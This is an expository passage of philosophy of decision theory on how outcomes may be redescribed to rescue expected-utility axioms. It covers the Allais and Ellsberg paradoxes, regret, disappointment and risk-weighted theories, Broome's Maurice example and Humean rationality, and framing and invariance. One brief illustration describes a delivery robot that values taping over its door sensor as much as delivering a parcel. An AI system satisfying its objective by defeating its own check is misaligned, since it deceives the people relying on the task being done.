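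Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, make a related objection with a two-stage draw. In both q₁ and q₂, the first stage gives an 11 per cent chance of entering a second draw, which pays 500 with probability 10/11 and nothing otherwise. The remaining 89 per cent pays 100 in q₁ and nothing in q₂. The overall chances are the same as before. A person who loses in the second draw has missed 500 in either case, so they see no reason to be more disappointed in one than in the other. Since von Neumann and Morgenstern treat two-stage lotteries as equivalent to one-stage lotteries, a defender of their theory can't give the zeros different labels only in the one-stage version. The argument assumes that people stop thinking about prizes that the first stage has ruled out. That would be sensible, but people who feel regret don't always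 do it.

### Why any choices can maximize utility

The regret label at least refers to a feeling that people have. Without some restriction like this on labels, redescribing outcomes can make any pattern of choice consistent, as long as the agent chooses something from every menu it faces.

1. Replace each option x on a menu M with the outcome "x, chosen from M".
2. Give this outcome a utility of 1 if the agent chooses x from M, and 0 if it doesn't.
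3. Since the agent chooses something from M, the highest utility available there is 1, and the options with that utility are exactly the ones it chooses.

So the agent maximizes utility on M. The same holds for every other menu, and the utilities assigned for different menus can't conflict, because no outcome belongs to two menus.

For example, take someone who chooses tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea. "Tea, when the alternative was coffee" has a utility of 1 and "tea, when the alternative was juice" has a utility of 0, and the circle is gone. The method also works for gambles. We label every prize with its gamble as well as its menu, and give a utility of 1 to all the prizes of a chosen gamble and 0 to all the prizes of a rejected one. The chosen gamble has an expected utility of 1 and the rejected one 0, whatever the probabilities are, so the choices reveal nothing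 about the agent's beliefs. (A parallel construction uses the agent's whole history in place of the menu.)

Strictly, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem also requires preferences over gambles that nobody could offer, such as a coin toss between "tea, when the alternative was coffee" and "juice, when the alternative was tea". A theorist can fill in those preferences by averaging the invented utilities. The agent then satisfies all four axioms, partly because of preferences it has never shown.

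Decision theorists noticed the danger early, as Baccelli and Mongin recount. In 1968 Howard Raiffa complained that with this flexibility "no longer is zero the same as zero". Amos Tversky wrote in 1975 that without restrictions on how we interpret outcomes, the theory "becomes empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints". In 1979 Kenneth MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson made the same point about Savage's axiom that a person's choice of which event to bet on shouldn't depend on the size of the prize. If theorists redefined the prizes at every apparent violation, they argued, the axiom would be a tautology. MacCrimmon and Larsson wanted a balance between redefining outcomes and admitting that some violations are real.

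In *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doesn't think a balance is necessary. He accepts that any behaviour can fit expected utility theory and thinks the theory should allow this, because for any behaviour we can imagine an agent whose only goal is to behave that way. He thinks the dispute is largely verbal. Economists who want to derive laws of supply and demand define utility over goods and money, and that theory fails in Allais's case. Philosophers want a general account of how to pursue goals, so their outcomes include everything the agent cares about.

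That is a good reply about imaginary agents. But someone whose choices run in a circle may simply be confused, and the proof gives them the same utility function as someone who wants to choose in a circle. To tell the two apart, we need evidence about what the agent cares about, beyond the choices we are trying to explain.

### Baccelli and Mongin's test

Philosophers have proposed principles to limit which differences may count, but Baccelli and Mongin think these principles miss the main faults, because they take each redescription as it stands. Baccelli and Mongin raise three objections.

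The first is that the table with "zero with regret" is incomplete, because it includes regret only where it helps save the axioms. Someone who chooses p₁ and sees ball 5 has missed 500 and might regret that too. Once we include regret everywhere it belongs, the choice depends on how strong the different regrets are relative to each other, which the table doesn't show.

Baccelli and Mongin's second objection is that the relabelling makes the defence logically trivial. Allais's choices become consistent with the sure-thing principle only because it no longer applies to them. They want the principle, given the preference for p₁, to imply the preference for q₂ rather than merely permit it, so that the example becomes evidence for the principle.

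Baccelli and Mongin also object that redescriptions are isolated from decision theory. Economists have developed theories of regret, disappointment and good manners, but a philosopher who adds "with regret" to the description of an outcome usually ignores them. Baccelli and Mongin propose developing the redescription with those theories, then testing whether it explains the choices and still makes them consistent with the axiom.

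Baccelli and Mongin think Sen's examples pass imperfectly. For the cake, they use Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura's theory, in which a norm forbids certain options on each menu. They restate the contraction property so that it covers only permitted options. Because the norm forbids the medium piece when it is the largest, the property doesn't apply to the guest's choices. For the tea, they use Bossert's idea that an option can stand for a set of possible outcomes. The first invitation might lead to tea in a house with or without cocaine, and the offer of cocaine rules out the house without it. Both choices then follow from a single ranking, in which the uncertain invitation is better than staying at home, which is better than tea in a house with cocaine. Baccelli and Mongin still call the result trivial, because the first menu isn't part of the second.

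This seems too strict. Bossert's ranking predicts that the person will also stay at home if a friend mentions the cocaine and nobody offers any, which is a new prediction whether or not the contraction property applies. They also mention a redescription of the cake that labels pieces by rank, and it isn't even trivial in their sense. The guest chooses "next-to-largest" from "smallest, next-to-largest, largest", and the two-piece menu is "next-to-largest, largest". The shorter menu is then part of the longer one, and the contraction property correctly implies that the guest will take the next-to-largest piece again.

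The Allais paradox fails their test. They first try the minimax-regret rule. For each ball, the agent's regret is how much better the best available result would have been, and the agent chooses the lottery whose largest regret is smallest. The largest regret is u(500) − u(100) for p₁ and u(100) − u(0) for q₁. It is the same for p₂ and q₂ respectively, since the lotteries in each pair differ only on balls 1 to 11. The rule therefore selects p both times or q both times (or is indifferent both times). Other theories that compare regrets ball by ball have the same problem. Regret theories can reproduce Allais's choices if each lottery has its own separate draw, but then the table with one urn no longer describes the situation.

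Disappointment is more promising, because it compares a result with the other results of the same lottery. In a rule due to David Bell, a prize below the lottery's average payout loses utility, and loses more the further below it is. The average payouts are 100 for p₁, 139 for q₁, 11 for p₂ and 50 for q₂. Baccelli and Mongin judge each lottery by its worst result, which selects p₂ over q₂ because a zero is only 11 below the average in p₂ but 50 below in q₂. So their method does not give Allais's choices, although they say it does. Taking expected values can give them. Let the utilities of 0, 100 and 500 be 0, 60 and 110, and let the loss from disappointment be the square root of the shortfall. Then p₁ scores 60 and q₁ about 58.7, while p₂ scores about 3.6 and q₂ about 4.6.

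They conclude that regret theory preserves the sure-thing principle but doesn't explain the choices, while disappointment theory explains them but violates the principle. A defender of redescription can reply that disappointment theory violates the principle only if outcomes are sums of money. If the outcomes are "nothing, 139 below average" and "nothing, 50 below average", the principle doesn't apply. The charge of triviality remains, but Bell's rule resolves the other two charges because it covers every cell of the table with one formula from decision theory.

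**The Ellsberg paradox** comes closest to passing. Daniel Ellsberg's example concerns probabilities the agent doesn't know. In a simple version, an urn holds one red ball and two others, each black or yellow. Someone draws a ball, and the bets pay the following amounts in dollars.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| g₁ | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| f₂ | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| g₂ | 0 | 100 | 100 |

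Ellsberg preferred f₁ to g₁ and g₂ to f₂, because the chances of winning f₁ and g₂ are known to be one third and two thirds. These preferences break the sure-thing principle, since the bets in each pair pay the same on yellow. They also fit no assignment of probabilities, because the first preference requires red to be more likely than black, while the second requires "black or yellow" to be more likely than "red or yellow".

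Bradley, a philosopher, suggested adding to each outcome the chance of winning the bet, given what is in the urn, which removes the conflict with the sure-thing principle. Mongin and Baccelli reply that it would be more natural to add the chance of drawing a ball of that colour from that urn, but then the conflict returns. Both proposals describe outcomes more finely, so whether the conflict goes away depends on which detail is added.

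Baccelli and Mongin favour a treatment that separates uncertainty about what is in the urn from uncertainty about which ball comes out. The agent first works out a bet's expected utility for each possible urn, then applies a curved function to those values and averages the results over the urns. Suppose that winning has a utility of 1 and losing 0, and that the function is the square root. Suppose also that the agent gives a probability of one quarter to two black balls, one half to one of each colour, and one quarter to two yellow.

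| Bet | Chance of winning: two black | One of each | Two yellow | Average square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.58 |
| g₁ | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.49 |
| f₂ | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.80 |
| g₂ | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.82 |

This gives Ellsberg's preferences, but the outcomes are still 100 dollars and nothing. Only the states and the rule for combining values have changed. The new rule isn't ordinary expected utility, although each of its two stages is. So the most successful of the three cases depends little on redescribing outcomes.

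### Adding what might have happened

Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, treat regret as one example of a wider pattern in which the value of what happens depends on what could have happened. Their other main example comes from the economist Peter Diamond. Ann and Bob have equal claims to a single kidney, and many people would rather toss a coin than give it to either of them outright. If the only outcomes are "Ann gets it" and "Bob gets it", the value of the toss is an average of their values, so it can't be higher than both.

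Bradley and Stefánsson start from Jeffrey's theory, in which agents value propositions, and add propositions about what would have happened. "The coin lands heads and Bob gets the kidney, but Ann would have got it on tails" can then be worth more than "Bob gets the kidney, and would have got it on tails too". If the first is worth 10 and the second 6, and the values are the same with Ann and Bob swapped, the toss is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10, while giving the kidney straight to Bob is worth 6. A similar explanation applies to Allais's choices, because winning nothing is worse if the other lottery would certainly have paid.

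The new propositions show what fairness and regret consist of in these cases, whereas writing "fair" or "with regret" in a table only labels them. The same method also works for both. The agent's preferences over all these propositions must also satisfy Bolker's axioms. But this doesn't save the sure-thing principle, and Bradley and Stefánsson don't want to save it. They reserve the name "expected utility" for theories that include such a principle, and they prove that, in their framework, these theories implausibly require an agent to treat what happens as probabilistically independent of what would have happened otherwise. Suppose you know that a prize is in one of two boxes, and you open one and find it empty. It can't be irrational to be sure that you would have won with the other box. They conclude that rationality doesn't require maximizing expected utility.

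Their theory leaves open which possibilities an agent cares about, and they say that explaining why people care about them is a further task for ethics and psychology. "I took tea and could have had coffee" is a proposition about what might have happened, and it contains much the same information as a menu label. If an agent can value such propositions however it likes, Bolker's axioms won't rule out the person whose choices form a cycle.

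Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, keep von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms but expand each outcome to include the decision and the result that every available decision would have had. They show that preferences over lotteries on these outcomes satisfy the four axioms exactly when they maximize the expected value of some utility function. To get back to ordinary utility, which depends only on the decision and its actual result, they need a fifth axiom, that the agent is indifferent to the results of decisions it didn't take. So in their framework the first four axioms don't determine whether "zero" and "zero with regret" are different outcomes, and a theorist who wants to treat them as the same has to assume this separately.

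An example from the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil, who meant it as an objection, shows how much the four axioms allow. In a game of Russian roulette, a player chooses between two guns, the first with a one-in-six chance of killing and the second with a one-in-seven chance. The player assigns a utility of 1 to surviving the first gun when the second would have killed, 0.5 to surviving the second when the first would have killed, and 0 to everything else. If the guns are independent, the first has an expected utility of 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42, and the second has 0.5 × 6/7 × 1/6 = 3/42. The player therefore chooses the gun that is more likely to kill, without breaking any of the four axioms.

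Koch and colleagues answer that the same numbers can be reasonable in other cases. For example, a judge might think it worse to cause a new crime by imposing bail than to fail to prevent one by releasing someone. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but we tell the two cases apart by what we know about guns and courts.

### Adding the risk itself

Regret and fairness don't explain why some people dislike exposure to loss even when a gamble turns out well. According to Bradley and Stefánsson, the philosopher Paul Weirich argued in 1986 that an option's risk is one of its consequences, which would cover these people. On this view, the zero in q₁ becomes "nothing, after taking this risk", and the prize of 500 includes the same risk. The view leaves open how to measure the risk and how much an agent may mind it. And if every gamble has a different risk, every gamble has its own outcomes,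 which is close to labelling each prize with its gamble.

Buchak put the risk into the rule and left the outcomes alone. As Briggs (2015), in *Risk and Rationality*, a review of Buchak's book of the same name, explains, the theory is a rival account of ideal rationality and not just a description of how people behave. The agent has a risk function r as well as probabilities and utilities. For a gamble that gives a better prize with probability p and a worse one otherwise, the risk-weighted value is

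u(worse) + r(p)·[u(better) − u(worse)].

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent is cautious, and an even chance of 20 or 100 units of utility is worth 20 + 0.25 × 80 = 40, less than its expected utility of 60. The same risk function produces Allais's choices. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for his three prizes, p₁ is worth 1 and q₁ about 0.99, while p₂ is worth 0.0121 and q₂ 0.02.

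In *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, Pettigrew (2015) argues that orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory can. The blog post *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014) describes the method, which assigns utilities to pairs of an outcome and an act, such as "100, from the coin toss". A pair's utility is the utility of getting the same prize for certain, multiplied by a factor that depends on the risk function. In the example, this factor is r(0.5)/0.5 = 0.5 for the better prize and (1 − r(0.5))/0.5 = 1.5 for the worse one. The pairs are therefore worth 50 and 30, and their ordinary average is 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 30 = 40, which matches Buchak's figure.

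The fixed multipliers matter because if we could choose the utility of every pair freely, almost any probabilities and utilities would fit the agent's choices, a problem Buchak calls "belief and desire proliferation". With the multipliers fixed, preferences that satisfy Buchak's axioms determine a single probability function, and determine the utilities up to the choice of zero and unit. We can then use some of the agent's choices to help predict others, which would be impossible if every act had its own unrelated outcomes.

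Buchak also objects that an agent reasoning about means and ends should give basic utilities only to ends, whereas the pairs mix the two. The post replies, adapting an example from Bernard Williams, that it isn't irrational to think killing someone oneself is worse than someone else killing that person in the same way. An act can matter as well as its result, and the prize received for certain can serve as the reference point for valuing the pair. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak maintains that Pettigrew's arguments fail and that expected utility theory can't capture these preferences.

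The post also explains the numbers psychologically, saying that the cautious agent values the 20 at 30 when it comes from the coin toss because the toss gave it a chance of something better. This explanation depends on where we set the zero of the utility scale. If we subtract 100 from both utilities, the prizes are worth −80 and 0, and the multiplier of 1.5 makes the worse prize −120, so the agent seems to value that prize less when it comes from the toss. The ranking of gambles is the same in both cases, so the preferences alone can't show which description of the agent's feelings is right.

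Pettigrew's version and Buchak's allow exactly the same preferences over gambles, so we can't tell from choices alone whether an agent cares about risk as part of the outcome or applies a cautious rule to outcomes described without risk. Behaviourists and mentalists will disagree about whether there is any difference, as they did over the guest's apples.

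## Which differences between outcomes count

In *Weighing Goods* (1991) and again in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), the philosopher John Broome used the ease of redescribing outcomes to argue against a view of preference that many decision theorists take for granted. The view goes back to David Hume, who thought that preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger need not involve any mistake of reasoning. Broome calls someone who puts no rational limits on preferences an extreme Humean. A moderate Humean agrees that no single preference is irrational, but holds that some combinations are.

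Moderate Humeans accept two kinds of constraint. One concerns means and ends. If you prefer the result of act A to the result of act B, and care about neither act for its own sake, it is irrational to prefer B to A. The other is consistency, which covers transitivity and the rest of the axioms. Within these constraints, the agent may care about whatever it likes, and so presumably may distinguish whatever outcomes it likes. Broome thinks this position is unstable.

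### Maurice's holiday

Broome's example is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to going mountaineering, and going mountaineering to staying at home. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, sets out his reasons. Cities bore Maurice, so he would rather be at home than in Rome. Mountaineering frightens him, so he would rather be in Rome than up a mountain. But to stay at home when he could have gone mountaineering would be cowardly, and he doesn't want to be a coward. (Choosing Rome over the mountains strikes him as cultured, so cowardice doesn't come into it.)

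Maurice's preferences are circular (H ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H, where H is home, R is Rome and M is mountaineering). The usual repair is to split "home" into Hᵣ, staying at home when the alternative was Rome, and Hₘ, staying at home when the alternative was mountaineering. His preferences are then Hᵣ ≻ R ≻ M ≻ Hₘ. These are no longer circular, and utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0 fit all three of his choices.

Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, reconstructs Broome's argument in seven steps, which come to this:

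1. Rational preferences are transitive.
2. Maurice seems rational, yet his preferences among H, R and M are not transitive.
3. Splitting "home" removes the conflict.
4. If we may split outcomes however we like, we can do the same for anybody, and transitivity rules nothing out.
5. So rationality must either forbid some splits or require indifference between some of the outcomes they produce.
6. A moderate Humean can accept neither.
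7. So a moderate Humean must become an extreme one or stop being a Humean.

Broome offers two alternative rules for step 5. His principle of individuation counts two outcomes as different exactly when they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a justifier. His rational requirement of indifference lets us distinguish outcomes as finely as we like, but forbids preferring one outcome to another unless they differ by a justifier.

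These rules give the same verdicts. Under both, Maurice is irrational if and only if cowardice is not a justifier. If it isn't, the principle of individuation treats Hᵣ and Hₘ as one outcome, which makes his preferences circular. The requirement of indifference treats them as two outcomes but requires him to be indifferent between them, and he can't be, because Hᵣ ≻ R ≻ M ≻ Hₘ puts Hᵣ above Hₘ.

A moderate Humean can't accept the requirement of indifference because it can rule out a single preference considered by itself. If cowardice is not a justifier, Maurice is wrong to prefer Hᵣ to Hₘ whatever else he prefers. Although the principle of individuation looks more neutral, nobody can apply it without first judging which preferences are reasonable, because it contains the words "makes it rational".

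Suppose the Humean refuses both rules and lets Maurice label every option with the alternative he turned down. His three choices then involve six outcomes: Hᵣ ≻ Rₕ, Rₘ ≻ Mᵣ and Mₕ ≻ Hₘ. As with the menu labels for tea, coffee and juice, no outcome appears twice, so these preferences can't violate transitivity, nor can any others between pairs of options he might face. Broome calls those practical preferences and concludes that a Humean must accept that "rationality does not constrain practical preferences", which leaves such a Humean moderate only about preferences that never lead to a choice.

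### Three ways to individuate outcomes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) names James Dreier and Philip Pettit, along with Broome, as philosophers who have addressed when similar-looking outcomes differ. Dreier and Pettit both base their answers on facts about the agent, whereas Broome bases his on good reasons.

On Dreier's account, two outcomes are different if the agent prefers one to the other. Maurice prefers Hᵣ to Hₘ, so they are different outcomes, whether or not he is right to mind being a coward.

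Pettit thinks people choose between outcomes because of the outcomes' properties. In Mamou's illustration, John wants to go to the cinema tonight, but this will disappoint his mother, who hoped to spend the evening with him. The evening out therefore has a property John wants and one he doesn't. On Pettit's view, two outcomes are different if they differ in a property the agent desires or is averse to. Pettit also concludes that decision theory depends on everyday psychology, because the theory takes attitudes to outcomes as its input and everyday psychology is needed to specify what the outcomes are.

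The three accounts give the same result for Maurice, if cowardice really is bad, but different results in some other cases. Filipović describes an investor, Herb, who is choosing between shares in Fiat, Renault and Volkswagen and wants only the highest return. Herb hates the idea of buying Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen, and of buying Volkswagen when the alternative is Renault, but he likes the idea of buying Fiat when the alternative is Renault. His preferences are circular, and he can split "Fiat" into different outcomes just as Maurice split "home".

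| Pair of outcomes | Broome: justifiers | Dreier: the agent's preferences | Pettit: desired properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home with and without cowardice, for Maurice | two, if cowardice is bad | two | two |
| The same pair, for a traveller who doesn't mind being a coward | two, if cowardice is bad | one | one |
| A quiet hotel and one near the station, for a guest who wants both things and finds the hotels equally good | two | one | two |
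| Fiat instead of Renault and Fiat instead of Volkswagen, for Herb | one | two | two, if Herb cares about the pairing itself |

The hotel example shows what Pettit's account adds to Dreier's. If we merge the two hotels because the guest is indifferent between them, we lose the information that earplugs would make him prefer the one by the station. Desired properties can also matter in more than one choice. Someone who dislikes cowardice should dislike it when a friend needs defending as well as when planning a holiday, so we can check Maurice's explanation against his other choices. It is harder to think of other choices that Herb's feelings about Fiat and Volkswagen would affect.

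On Broome's account, good reasons fix the outcome space, so two people facing the same options have the same outcomes even if they care about different things. On Dreier's and Pettit's accounts, the agent's own psychology fixes it. The delivery robot, for example, ranks a strip of tape over its door sensor as highly as a delivered parcel. Broome would count these as two outcomes, since it is reasonable to prefer a delivery. Dreier would count them as one, because the way the robot was built and trained left it indifferent between them.

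Broome's two rules would not let the robot's owner call it irrational. They disallow preferences that have no justifier, but the robot's fault is that it lacks a preference it ought to have. To call the robot irrational, we would need the principle that an agent must prefer the better of two outcomes, which is much stronger than anything Broome needs to deal with Maurice.

### How to recognise a justifier

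For Broome, a difference between outcomes is a justifier if it changes how good the outcome is. Cowardice makes staying at home worse, so it qualifies. Filipović changes the story to show how quickly this test becomes difficult to apply. Suppose that if Maurice stayed at home, he would watch a documentary about mountains. He would feel silly watching it after turning down a trip to the mountains, but not after turning down Rome. His preferences are the same as before, but now only a feeling distinguishes the two ways of staying at home.

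To decide whether the feeling is a justifier, we have to ask whether it makes the outcome worse. But that seems to depend on whether Maurice is right to let a rejected alternative bother him, which is what we wanted to use the rule to decide. If silliness counts, Filipović asks why Herb's hatred of buying a Fiat instead of a Volkswagen shouldn't count too. Broome would then need a list of permitted feelings. If silliness doesn't count, Maurice may wonder what he gains by being rational, since he would have to ignore something he minds.

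The circle is real, but Broome can accept it. People argue all the time about whether a feeling is worth taking seriously, and they don't expect a definition to settle it. He does have to give up the idea that decision theory could settle the list of outcomes without help from ethics. His principle is also limited as a guide to action. *Decision Theory and Rationality*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a 2009 book by the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, points out that a theory can guide people's actions only through what they believe, so facts about the good that they don't know are of no use to them. If Maurice has never realised that cowardice is bad, or wrongly believes that it is, Broome's principle can't help him decide, though it may help somebody else assess him.

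### Choices that nobody could face

In *Rational preference* (1996), Dreier tried to defend the moderate Humean by taking seriously the preferences that Broome thought were of little help. Maurice can never choose between Hᵣ, staying at home when the alternative is Rome, and M, mountaineering, because when the alternative is mountaineering, staying at home is Hₘ. But he can still ask himself whether he would rather be at home with nothing to be ashamed of or up a mountain.

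This gives Dreier a test. Maurice prefers Hᵣ to R and R to M, so transitivity requires him to prefer Hᵣ to M. If he does, his split is genuine and his preferences are rational. If he would rather be up the mountain even when no cowardice is involved, his preferences are irrational, however finely we describe them. They are also irrational if he hadn't noticed that they were circular, or had noticed but didn't care which alternative he was turning down. Transitivity does therefore rule out some preferences, without anyone judging what Maurice ought to care about.

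A behaviourist about preference can't use this test, because no choice could reveal the preference for Hᵣ over M. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists preferences over impossible objects as one of the two main worries about refining outcomes, along with triviality. Filipović is less worried, noting that Savage's theory already asks agents to rank constant acts, few of which anyone could perform. Maurice's task is easier than ranking an act that leaves him soaked by rain on a dry day, because both of the situations he has to compare are possible, even though a choice between them is not.

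Mamou has two counterexamples to the test. One is Mauricette, who makes the same three choices as Maurice for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home, and she loves Rome even more than skiing. But being in Rome when she could have stayed home makes her homesick, so she prefers home to Rome. Her choices seem as reasonable as Maurice's, yet nothing in the story suggests that she prefers Hᵣ to M. She likes skiing better than being at home, whatever the alternative to staying home was. So passing the test isn't necessary for being rational.

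Mamou wrongly applies Maurice's test to Mauricette. She cares how she came to be in Rome, so Rome is the outcome to split, and her preferences are Rₘ ≻ M ≻ H ≻ Rₕ. Transitivity then requires her to prefer Rome without homesickness over staying at home, and skiing over Rome with homesickness. Both preferences fit her story, and if she denied either, we would have reason to doubt the story.

Alanis is like Mauricette, except that she also prefers Hᵣ to M, because she would enjoy the relief of not being homesick in Rome even more than skiing. This preference lets her pass Maurice's test, but Mamou thinks it doesn't explain her circle, so passing isn't sufficient either. But Alanis's preferences over the six labelled outcomes are consistent, and consistency is all a moderate Humean requires. Mamou wants a theory that also explains which comparison motivates her.

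Mamou anticipates that Dreier could test every labelled outcome, and replies that this asks too much, because people would have to work through a long series of impossible choices before they could call themselves rational. That is a fair objection to the test as advice, but it matters less if the test describes what consistency is, since nobody checks all their beliefs for consistency either.

Herb is a more serious difficulty. He may well tell us that he prefers Fiat-instead-of-Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat-instead-of-Volkswagen. If he does, he passes the test, but Filipović objects that adding impossible preferences to Herb's circular preferences doesn't make the circle any more sensible.

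But a moderate Humean also has a constraint on means and ends, and Herb is supposed to want only a high return. A Fiat share pays the same whether the alternative was Renault or Volkswagen. If Herb doesn't care about the pairing for its own sake, his preferences fail as means to his end, and relabelling the outcomes won't help. Filipović also considers a version in which Herb expects Italian shares to do worse when the alternative is German, because of Italy's subordination to Germany in the Second World War. This Herb has a false belief about shares, and Hume allowed that we can criticise a desire that rests on a false judgement. But if Herb simply detests buying Fiat instead of Volkswagen, for reasons unrelated to money, the moderate Humean has to call him rational. That is odd, though perhaps no odder than Hume's claim that someone who would rather see the world destroyed than have a scratched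 finger need not be unreasonable.

### Handing the question to another theory

Mamou's own answer to Broome is that step 6 is false. A decision theorist who describes a problem assumes, without saying so, that the description includes everything the agent cares about. Mamou calls this assumption the relevance claim. For example, describing bets on the colour of a ball only by their payouts assumes that the gambler takes no pleasure in the colours. Maurice can say that H, R and M cover everything that matters to him, or that Hᵣ, Hₘ, R and M do, but he can't say both. Under decision theory, his preferences are irrational if the shorter list is right, but not if the longer one is. Decision theory doesn't determine which list is right. Mamou argues that moderate Humeanism doesn't either, because it only concerns preferences over an existing list, and that it is therefore a category mistake to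 demand that it limit the splitting of outcomes.

Mamou considers whether the problem would be avoided in Jeffrey's theory, which requires coarse and fine descriptions to agree. Let "home" be worth 3 without cowardice and 0 with it, Rome 2 and mountaineering 1. If Maurice thinks cowardice is as likely as not given that he stays at home, "home" is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5, which puts it below Rome and above mountaineering. Two of his three choices go against that ranking. But this makes him irrational only if he was choosing plain "home", and he wasn't, because he knew the alternative each time. One could insist that he treat an offer of "home" as plain "home". Mamou replies that this would constrain how he understands an offer and has little to do with rationality.

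So Mamou wants a separate theory of representation, which would specify how to describe an agent's situation before decision theory is applied. Filipović doubts that there could be a good one. If agents decide what is relevant under the theory, Herb's pairings are relevant to Herb. If the theory overrules agents, somebody has to decide which of their concerns don't count, as Broome said. Mamou admits that an argument against Humeans might still succeed at this earlier stage. That is a large admission, because it leaves intact Broome's main point that something other than consistency has to settle the list of differences that count. Mamou denies only that this point refutes the moderate Humean.

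Filipović would rather not split outcomes this way. Outcomes should be the things an agent can choose, exchange and end up with regardless of what else was on offer, so for Maurice they are home, Rome and mountaineering. A stolen $100 and a gift of $100 are still different outcomes, because their histories don't depend on the alternatives. Maurice's fear of cowardice, however, belongs to his reasoning about the outcomes rather than to the outcomes. On this view, his preferences are both circular and rational, so transitivity isn't a universal requirement. Filipović suggests that someone like Maurice could choose by a simpler rule, such as taking the first option he finds acceptable.

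This resembles the model of the dinner guest with plain apples and a separate rule of manners. But the simpler rule doesn't produce the choices we started with. If Maurice finds all three holidays acceptable, he takes whichever comes first, and his dread of being a coward no longer affects what he does. In *Localism in decision theory*, Schwarz takes the opposite position. He uses "localism" for the view that only local features of outcomes may matter, such as the size of a prize but not the risk taken to get it. He points out that people care about more than that without being irrational.

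### One event, two descriptions

Staying at home after turning down a trip to the mountains and staying at home after turning down a trip to Rome are at least different events. Cases where a single event is described in two ways are harder.

Most decision theorists accept a principle of invariance, also called extensionality: how we describe an outcome should make no difference to how we value it. The standard example is a pair of choices that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman put to people in 1981. A disease will kill 600 people unless somebody acts. Programme A will save 200, while programme B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people choose A. In the other version, 400 people will die under programme C, while under D there is a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will. Most people choose D. Yet A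 and C are the same programme, and so are B and D. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that invariance is "normatively indispensable", although people constantly violate it. (Researchers have since put similar questions to language models.)

Some philosophers think that violating it can be rational. Frederic Schick argued in the 1990s that beliefs and desires don't fully explain what people do, because how they understand their acts also matters. One of his examples was George Orwell, who as a soldier in Spain didn't shoot an enemy running along a trench and holding up his trousers. Orwell had come to shoot fascists, but a man holding up his trousers looked to him like a fellow creature. Shooting him would have been both shooting a fascist and shooting a fellow creature. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists Schick among the theorists who make outcomes finer. His example shows how odd that can be, since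 the finer outcomes are two ways of seeing the same shot.

In *Against extensionality*, Bermúdez (2022) gives the fullest recent defence. He concedes that the people in the disease experiments were making a mistake. They typically didn't see that the programmes were the same, and many people change their answers when somebody points this out. His own cases involve people who know that there is only one outcome. In Aeschylus's play, Agamemnon can get a wind for his fleet only by sacrificing his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis. He prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, and he prefers failing his ships and people to murdering his daughter. Yet he knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same outcome.

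If o is the outcome, F₁(o) and F₂(o) are the two ways of framing it, and A is the alternative, then the agent prefers F₁(o) to A and A to F₂(o). Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical. They don't form a cycle, because the agent doesn't prefer F₂(o) to F₁(o). They would form one only if we replaced both framed outcomes with o itself. He argues that we shouldn't do this, because people always choose between outcomes as they see them.

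His argument that this can be rational is roughly that people facing real decisions have to construct the list of outcomes themselves, and they look for reasons as they do so. Reasons depend on frames. Macbeth, for example, sees reason to kill King Duncan when he thinks of it as bravely taking the throne, but finds it unthinkable when he thinks of it as murdering a guest. Someone who wants to take full account of a complicated situation has to consider it in more than one frame. If this process produces quasi-cyclical preferences, they are rational because the process is.

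Bermúdez applies this to a more everyday problem, self-control. At the moment of temptation, someone prefers another drink now to a clear head tomorrow. But she may prefer having resisted the drink to having it, even though she knows that resisting it and waking with a clear head are the same outcome. Thinking of it as resistance lets her hold out while still doing what she most prefers. There is evidence that such reframing works. In a 1975 experiment by Walter Mischel and a colleague, children could have a small treat at once or a larger one if they waited. Those prompted to think of marshmallows as white, puffy clouds waited 13 minutes on average, compared with 5 for those prompted to think of them as yummy and chewy.

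### Aspects and incomplete preferences

Weisel and Zultan (2022), in *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives*, object that Bermúdez confuses preferences over outcomes with preferences over aspects of outcomes. To illustrate, suppose that obeying Artemis is worth 10 to Agamemnon, murdering his daughter −12, and failing his ships −5. If he compares these aspects one at a time, he ranks obeying Artemis above failing his ships, and failing his ships above murdering his daughter, as Bermúdez describes. But the sacrifice involves both obedience and murder, so it is worth 10 − 12 = −2, and he prefers it to failing his ships. If the murder were worth −20, he would prefer to fail them. Either way, he has one preference between two outcomes, and the frames only draw his attention to different aspects of the sacrifice.

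The woman resisting the drink fits this treatment even better. Bermúdez says that she may value having resisted because it is virtuous, or because it suggests that she will resist again. If we list only "clear head tomorrow", we leave out these further facts about the evening. Once we add them, she has an ordinary preference for one fully described outcome over another, which does not violate invariance.

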